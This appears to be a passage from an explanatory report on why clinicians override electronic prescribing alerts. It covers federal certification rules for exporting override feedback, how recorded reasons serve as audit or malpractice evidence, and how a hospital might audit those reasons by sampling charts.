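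Baysari, Zheng and colleagues tested whether faster responses to alerts are less accurate. They gave 127 university students 60 prescribing tasks in which 10%, 50% or 80% of orders set off an alert. All the students then completed the same 20 tasks with the same ten alerts. Students from the 10% group took a median of 15.6 seconds over each alert, compared with 10.8 and 10.2 seconds in the other two groups. But they were no more accurate, and the time spent on an alert was unrelated to whether the response was correct.

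This supports the view that people can speed up without making worse decisions. However, the students had little clinical knowledge, and the task sheets contained everything they needed to judge an alert. The median time in every group was also more than four times the Duke inpatient median, so the result doesn't show that a two-second response is as good as a ten-second one.

The Singapore study is the most direct evidence on clinicians who give the same response again and again. Wang and colleagues followed 1,152 physicians from the day the hospital introduced the catheter alert. It appeared 66,049 times, and physicians dismissed it 91.2% of the time. They calculated each physician's habit strength, H, with a formula that updates after every alert:

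new H = old H + α(a − old H)

Here a is 1 if the physician dismissed the alert and 0 otherwise, α sets how quickly the habit builds, and H, the habit strength, starts at 0. If α is 0.05, ten dismissals in a row raise H to 0.40 and 60 raise it to 0.95. A physician whose habit strength was one standard deviation higher had 64% to 81% higher odds of dismissing the next alert, depending on the value of α.

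The "habit strength" formula uses only past responses, so it cannot distinguish habit from repeated, deliberate decisions. A physician who carefully considered the catheter on 60 occasions and dismissed the alert each time would also score 0.95. The alert returned whenever a physician opened the patient's record, about eight times per physician for each patient, and most of those repeats would have contained nothing new. Wang and colleagues do not claim that habit caused the dismissals.

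The fall in response time is also uncertain. Only physicians who saw the alert at least 60 times contributed to the average of 2.43 seconds, and they may have been quicker from the start. When the researchers compared each physician only with themselves, the link between habit strength and faster responses was weaker and not significant at the 5% level.

Other details suggest that physicians dismissed the alert out of habit. A physician who had decided to keep the catheter in could have stopped the alert by recording a reason. Physicians instead kept dismissing it, which suggests that many had not decided or found it easier to click again than to explain. Interns dismissed the alert about as quickly as specialists, so clinical expertise does not explain the speed, although familiarity with this particular alert might.

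These physicians dismissed the alert without giving a reason, so the study does not show whether they would have repeated a coded reason. Hospitals could apply the same approach to their own lists. A doctor who answers 60 warnings about the same two drugs with "will monitor" may be following a settled and sensible policy. If the warnings concerned different drugs and the doctor answered each in two seconds, it is much harder to believe that the doctor judged each one separately.

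Logs can also show what a clinician looked at next. *Use of Electronic Health Record Access and Audit Logs* tracked 616 alerts that did not interrupt primary care physicians, who opened them from a list. Physicians went straight to the patient's record after 34% of the alerts. They did so after 28% of alerts that only gave information and 55% of those that recommended a medication, though only 31 alerts recommended one. When physicians did not open the record, the alert stayed on the screen for a median of 15 seconds.

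Opening the record is better evidence of thought than a long dwell time, because the physician has looked for information. For the warfarin alert, the equivalent would be opening the patient's INR results before choosing "will monitor". A physician who had checked the INR five minutes earlier would have no reason to look again, so the log would also need to cover the time before the alert.

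## Whether a recorded reason can serve as audit or legal evidence

To use override reasons as evidence, a hospital needs retrievable records that identify the clinician and the patient. US federal rules affect this mainly through health record software. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the Department of Health and Human Services, sets the criteria that this software must meet for federal certification. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) reports that certification is voluntary for developers, but that hospitals rely on it to take part in Medicare's interoperability programmes.

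### What US certification requires

The relevant criterion is 45 CFR 170.315(b)(11), and ONC's *Decision support interventions* (2024) gives its text. "Decision support interventions" is the regulation's name for alerts, reminders and similar tools. Certified software must let users give electronic feedback on some of these, and must let a limited group of staff export the feedback in a form that a computer can process. Each exported record must contain at least:

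- the intervention;
- the action taken;
- the user's feedback, "if applicable";
- the user;
- the date;
- the location.

The words "if applicable" make the reason optional, so the record of an override can be complete without one. The criterion governs what the software can do, so a hospital that never asks its clinicians for reasons does not breach it. ONC's *9 Key Functionalities and Requirements of the New (b)(11) DSI Criterion* (2024) lists viewing, accepting, declining, ignoring, overriding and modifying the intervention as possible user actions. HL7's feedback message allows only "accepted" and "overridden".

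The six required items identify the user, which HL7's message does not, but they omit the patient, the wording of the alert, and the list of reasons on the screen. They include the date but not the time of day, so an auditor could not calculate the dwell time from them. Developers can add the missing information because the six items are a minimum, but a hospital that plans to check reasons against charts should find out whether its own export includes the patient.

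The feedback requirement covers only "evidence-based" interventions, which rest on clinical research or guidelines and must use at least one of eight kinds of data, including diagnoses, medications, laboratory results and vital signs. The Partners alert about digoxin and low potassium would probably qualify. The warfarin alert would not, because checks for drug interactions and drug allergies have a separate criterion, 170.315(a)(4), and this one covers only interventions "in addition to" those checks. The export requirement therefore leaves out these two kinds of alert, which researchers have studied most.

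### The 2026 changes

The criterion is still in force in early December 2026, but a narrower version is about to replace it. ONC's *HTI-5 Proposed Rule Chart* listed 34 certification criteria for removal and seven, including this one, for revision. The proposed removals included the criteria on tamper-resistant logs, audit reports and the auditing of actions on health information. Those criteria matter for override reasons because a log that someone could edit undetected after a patient was harmed would be poor evidence.

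The final rule was less drastic. Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, reports that ONC removed 14 criteria, revised seven and left 39 intact. The rule kept "foundational" privacy and security requirements, the group that includes the audit-log criteria. It takes effect on December 28, 2026, except for a few provisions that follow on January 1, according to the Government Accountability Office's report to Congress, *Department of Health and Human Services*.

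Pennic lists the removal of the decision-support criterion's paragraphs on risk management and on "source attributes", which are labels describing how a tool was built and tested. Pennic does not list the feedback paragraph, so the export requirement apparently survives. A hospital that depends on it should still check the amended regulation once it takes effect.

### Disagreeing with an AI recommendation

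The feedback requirement has never covered AI tools, which are classified separately in the criterion as predictive interventions. ONC defines these as technology that learns relationships from training data and produces an output such as a prediction or a recommendation. Certified software must be able to export a doctor's reason for dismissing a guideline-based reminder about blood pressure, but it does not have to be able to do so when the doctor dismisses a sepsis warning from a trained model.

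The 2026 rule also makes some reasons for disagreeing with AI harder to check. Suppose a doctor dismisses the sepsis warning and types "not tested in dialysis patients". Until December 28, a developer that supplies such a tool with certified software must provide 31 source attributes, including descriptions of the training data, the intended patients and the tool's known limits. An auditor could look there for evidence about dialysis patients, though ONC allowed developers to mark details of external validation as unavailable. After that date, the hospital will have this information only if it got it from the developer another way, such as under its contract.

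One reason ONC gave for the change was that clinicians rarely opened these labels during care. Nonalgorithmic accepts this but argues that the labels mainly served the hospital staff who buy tools and oversee their safety. Override auditors would be in the same position as those staff, since they would consult the label weeks later, not at the bedside.

Nonalgorithmic recommends that hospitals keep their own record of overridden alerts, reversed outputs and the time each review took. Its example is WISeR, a Medicare pilot in which AI helps decide whether to approve treatments in advance. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and human review raised the approval rate to 84%. If the reviewers kept all the AI's approvals, they also approved 58% of the requests it had not (22 of every 38). Counting reversals reveals this disagreement without recorded reasons, but it doesn't establish who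 was right. To find that out, a hospital with a similar discrepancy would have to read a sample of the cases.

A reason for rejecting an AI recommendation is most useful if it names a fact that the tool lacked or misread. A reviewer can check "lactate high after seizure" but not "clinical judgement". The hospital also needs to store the output as the doctor saw it, along with the model version. With a rule-based alert, a reviewer can often apply the rule again and see why it fired. But a developer may have updated an AI model several times before the review, and the current version might give the same patient a different score.

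### How an override record reaches a court

In a US malpractice case, the patient generally has to show that the doctor's care fell below the accepted standard and that this caused the harm. Before trial, each side can demand relevant records from the other in a process called discovery. An override log is probably relevant if the alert warned of the harm that later occurred. The patient's lawyer may need to request the log by name, because override reasons are often stored outside the part of the record that other users can open.

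The judge then has to decide whether the reason is admissible. US courts generally exclude hearsay, which is a statement made outside court and offered to prove what it asserts. Two rules usually allow override reasons to be admitted anyway. Under the Federal Rules of Evidence, and similar state rules, a patient who sues a doctor can use the doctor's own statements against the doctor. A doctor or hospital that wants to rely on the reason can use the business records exception, which covers records that an organisation makes as a regular practice, at or near the time of the event, from information supplied by someone who knew about it.

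The other side can still object that the way the hospital produced the record makes it untrustworthy. A lawyer could cite studies of override logs in which doctors answered interaction alerts with "patient is NOT pregnant", or systems accepted "Gjgfh" as an explanation, and ask why the court should believe this entry. If the judge admits the record anyway, the same points affect how much weight it deserves.

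Hospitals can often keep their quality reviews out of court, because state laws protect peer review and a federal law protects some patient safety work. The protection varies between states and generally does not cover original records, so a court might see the override log but not the hospital's audit of it.

### How a reason can help or harm the doctor

Courts judge negligence mainly by what a reasonably careful doctor would have done. A doctor who overrode the warfarin alert out of habit may avoid liability if a careful colleague would have prescribed the same drugs with the same follow-up, while a doctor who thought hard but made an unreasonable choice may still be liable. So whether the doctor thought before overriding the alert matters less to a court than to a safety auditor, unless the patient alleges something worse than negligence, such as recklessness.

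Suppose the patient on warfarin bleeds six days after the override. The record might contain one of the following:

| Recorded reason | What else is in the chart | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| "INR 2.2 today, repeat Thursday" | Both results | Helps the doctor, by showing a plan and that the doctor carried it out |
| "Will monitor" | No INR test | Harms the doctor, by suggesting that they knew the precaution and did not take it |
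| "Will monitor" | INR tests on days 2 and 5 | Helps, though mostly because of the tests |
| None | INR tests on days 2 and 5 | Also helps, for the same reason |
| None | No INR test | Leaves the doctor to explain the decision from memory |

A doctor who writes "will monitor" and then doesn't may be in a worse position than one who gives no reason. The log already shows that the warning appeared, but a doctor who gave no reason can say that they missed it among dozens of others. That defence is weak, and having written "will monitor" makes it even harder to argue. The patient would still have to prove that a test would have led someone to prevent the bleed.

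Wright and colleagues list malpractice claims among the reasons for keeping these records but cite no case in which one helped. They suggest that "benefit outweighs risk" may be important evidence that the prescriber knew of the interaction and decided the drug was worth the risk. That seems right if the prescriber chose the phrase deliberately, but a phrase the prescriber would have clicked for any patient adds little to the log's record that the alert appeared.

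The hospital and the doctor may want different things from the record. Evidence that the warning appeared and the doctor acknowledged it helps the hospital show that its software worked, but the doctor then has to explain what happened next. The log can also hurt the hospital. If hundreds of clinicians typed that an alert was wrong and nobody fixed it, a lawyer could argue that the hospital had taught its staff to ignore warnings.

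### What a single entry can prove

A log entry may support several claims, and each needs different evidence.

| Claim | Evidence for it | What could be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The alert appeared on the screen | A display time in the log | The log may record only that a service sent the alert |
| A named clinician responded | The account that dismissed the alert | A colleague may have used a computer where that clinician was still logged in |
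| The clinician chose this reason | The stored code or text, with a copy of the list from that day | The software may have selected the code in advance or copied one comment to several alerts |
| The reason is true | Other entries, such as an INR result | The relevant care may have taken place elsewhere |
| Judgement came before the override | An earlier note, or a log entry showing that the clinician had opened the INR results | The clinician may have looked at them for another purpose |

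The hospital's technical staff can usually settle the first three claims, provided they have kept the right records. Old versions of the menu are easy to forget, but if the database holds only "reason 3" and the hospital has since reordered the menu, an auditor could attach the wrong words to thousands of overrides. A screenshot also matters because it shows whether the doctor's chosen reason was the only one visible or required scrolling to find.

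Whether judgement came first is a matter of inference, since no entry records a thought directly.

### When a reason is evidence of judgement

A reason supports the claim that a doctor thought about an alert only if doctors record that reason more often after thinking than after overriding by reflex. Statisticians express this as a likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = share of considered overrides with this reason / share of reflexive overrides with this reason

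After reading the reason, the auditor multiplies the earlier odds that the doctor thought about the alert by this ratio to get the new odds. The numbers below are hypothetical. The last two columns give the resulting chance that the doctor thought about the alert, first if doctors think about the alert in half of all overrides and then if they do so in only a fifth.

| What the doctor recorded | Considered overrides | Reflexive overrides | Likelihood ratio | If half are considered | If a fifth are |
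|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Will monitor", the first item on the list | 60% | 60% | 1 | 50% | 20% |
| A code further down the list | 20% | 10% | 2 | 67% | 33% |
| A specific statement that the chart confirms | 10% | 0.5% | 20 | 95% | 83% |
| Nothing, or nonsense | 10% | 29.5% | 0.34 | 25% | 8% |

In this example, "will monitor" is equally common in both groups, so it gives the auditor no evidence about judgement. The specific statement, "INR 2.2 today, repeat Thursday", is much stronger evidence because a doctor would rarely type it without looking at the INR.

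The code further down the list is weak evidence on its own. If only a fifth of a hospital's overrides are considered decisions, a doctor who chose that code probably still acted by reflex. In a civil case, the party making a claim generally has to show that it is more likely than not to be true. The same code would narrowly meet that standard in a hospital where half of overrides are considered decisions and fail it where only a fifth are, even if the doctor did the same thing in both. A court may reasonably refuse to decide what one doctor was thinking from an average across hundreds.

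Later events can give some evidence of whether a recorded reason was considered or reflexive. Suppose an INR test follows 80% of considered "will monitor" entries and 40% of reflexive ones, because the clinic tests many of these patients anyway. If the chance that an entry was considered starts at 50%, a completed test (likelihood ratio 2) raises it to 67%, and a missing test (likelihood ratio 20/60, or one third) lowers it to 25%.

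The ratios can change. If the software offered a button that inserted "INR checked, will repeat", doctors acting by reflex might enter that comment for 5% of overrides instead of 0.5%. The ratio would fall from 20 to 2, and the comment would be no stronger as evidence than a code, because entering it would no longer require looking at a result. An auditor also cannot multiply the ratios for ten identical comments by the same doctor as if they were independent, since the doctor may have worked out the phrase once and reused it.

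A hospital would have to estimate the percentages for its own alerts, which it could do roughly by interviewing clinicians within minutes of an override, or in a simulation. Without such estimates, an auditor can still rank reasons sensibly but should not assign a probability to any of them.

### An audit that a hospital could carry out

A hospital does not need to know what each doctor was thinking to learn whether its override reasons are true. It can sample charts. For each code, the number needed for a given margin of error is approximately:

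n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / E²

Here p is the expected share of true reasons, E is the margin of error and 1.96 corresponds to 95% confidence. Setting p at 0.5 gives the largest sample, so it is the safe choice when the share is unknown. A code that clinicians rarely use needs fewer charts, because the sample is then a large fraction of all the times it was used.

| Margin of error | Charts for a common code | Charts for a code used 200 times |
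|---|---|---|
| 15 percentage points | 43 | 36 |
| 10 percentage points | 97 | 66 |
| 5 percentage points | 385 | 132 |

A margin of error of ten percentage points is probably enough for most decisions about a list of reasons. In Boston, Slight and colleagues checked 121 promises to monitor, which gives a margin of about nine points, and this was enough to show that many had no confirmation. Auditing four common codes to within ten points each would require 388 charts. At ten minutes per chart, that is about 65 hours of work, not counting a second reviewer's check of a portion of them.

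The formula assumes that overrides are independent. If the auditors take five overrides from each prescriber, and results from the same prescriber have a correlation of 0.1, they need 1 + (5 − 1) × 0.1 = 1.4 times as many charts, or about 136 per code. Limiting the number of overrides from each prescriber keeps a few heavy users from deciding the result.

The sample should cover one type of alert at a time. Before opening any charts, the reviewers should write down what would confirm or contradict each reason. For the warfarin alert, the rules might look like this:

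| Reason | Confirmed by | Contradicted by | Unresolved if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will monitor | An INR test within the time set by the hospital's protocol | No test, for a patient who stayed in the hospital throughout | Another clinic may have tested the patient |
| Dose adjusted | A lower warfarin dose in the orders | The old dose, still being given on the ward | The doctor may have changed it by telephone |
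| Tolerated before | An earlier course of both drugs, with stable INR results | A bleed or a very high INR during that course | The earlier treatment was elsewhere |
| Benefit outweighs risk | A note from before the override that compares the options | An earlier note that reaches the opposite conclusion | The chart is silent, as it usually will be |

Unresolved charts can matter more than sample size. Suppose reviewers check 97 promises and find that doctors kept 40 and broke 30, but cannot resolve the other 27. The true share of promises kept could be anywhere from 41%, if doctors broke all the unresolved ones, to 69%, if they kept them all. Reading more charts would not narrow that range, but obtaining results from outside clinics would.

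The auditors also need a comparison group of overrides of the same alert with a different reason or none. If an INR test follows 60% of "will monitor" overrides and 60% of the others, the pharmacist can't use the recorded reason to predict who will have a test. With about 95 charts in each group, an audit would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 60% and 40%, so the samples above are nearly the right size for this too. The Boston study had no such comparison group, so it doesn't show whether patients whose doctors promised monitoring were any more likely to get it.

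One reviewer should judge whether the override was clinically right without seeing the recorded reason, and another should check whether the reason was true. Keeping the two results separate lets auditors distinguish cases that need different responses. If a sound prescription has a false reason, the list of reasons needs improving, but if a dangerous prescription has a true reason, someone should talk to the prescriber.

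Dwell time, or how long an alert stays open, can serve as a flag, but the hospital would need the times the alert appeared and closed, which the federal minimum doesn't include. A fixed cutoff would flag too much, since clinicians at Duke closed about a quarter of inpatient alerts in under two seconds. It would be better to look for prescribers who repeatedly answer warnings about different drugs faster than anyone could read the names. Such a pattern is a good reason to ask them about the alerts, but it cannot show that any particular override was wrong.

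If reviewers sample overrides a few days after the promised test is due, they can tell the doctor when it hasn't been done, and some of the patients might still benefit. Reviewing ten charts a week for each reason code would complete the sample in about ten weeks.

### Reasons for keeping the field, and the risk of defensive writing

The best argument for keeping override reasons is that clinicians record them before anyone knows how the patient will fare. A doctor who explains a decision after a bleed may misremember it or have a reason to make it sound better. A specific reason typed at the time is free of hindsight, and a tamper-resistant log makes it hard to change later. A chart note could serve the same purpose, but busy doctors don't write one for every drug interaction. Even a preset code, combined with a display time, is some evidence that the doctor had the chance to read the warning.

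This benefit comes almost entirely from entries that contain information about the patient. It supports giving doctors an easy way to record a reason when they have one. The case for making them pick a code every time is much weaker, because that mainly adds entries with a likelihood ratio near 1, which provide almost no evidence either way.

The main objection is that once doctors know their reasons will be audited, they will choose them with the audit in mind. Suppose doctors override 100 warfarin alerts, choosing "will monitor" for 60 patients and "benefit outweighs risk" for 40. Thirty of the 60 patients whose doctors promised monitoring get an INR test, and none of the others do. The hospital publishes the 50% result, and the doctors become more careful about what they promise. Over the next 100 overrides, they choose "will monitor" for only 20 patients, and 18 of those get the test,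 along with 12 of the other 80. The share of kept promises has risen from 50% to 90%, but the number of patients tested is still 30.

That improves only the records. The pharmacist can now trust "will monitor", but there are also 80 entries of "benefit outweighs risk" that nobody can check. To avoid mistaking better records for better monitoring, the hospital can also measure how many patients got the test, whatever reason their doctors gave. In this example, that figure would have stayed at 30 out of 100.

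Defensive writing is likely to be worst where audits score individuals. A hospital can reduce the pressure by reporting results by code and alert, and using them to remove useless options or put the INR order in the alert. It can also promise not to discipline anyone over a candid comment. But a patient's lawyer could still read that comment, so some doctors will keep choosing the wording they think would sound best in court.
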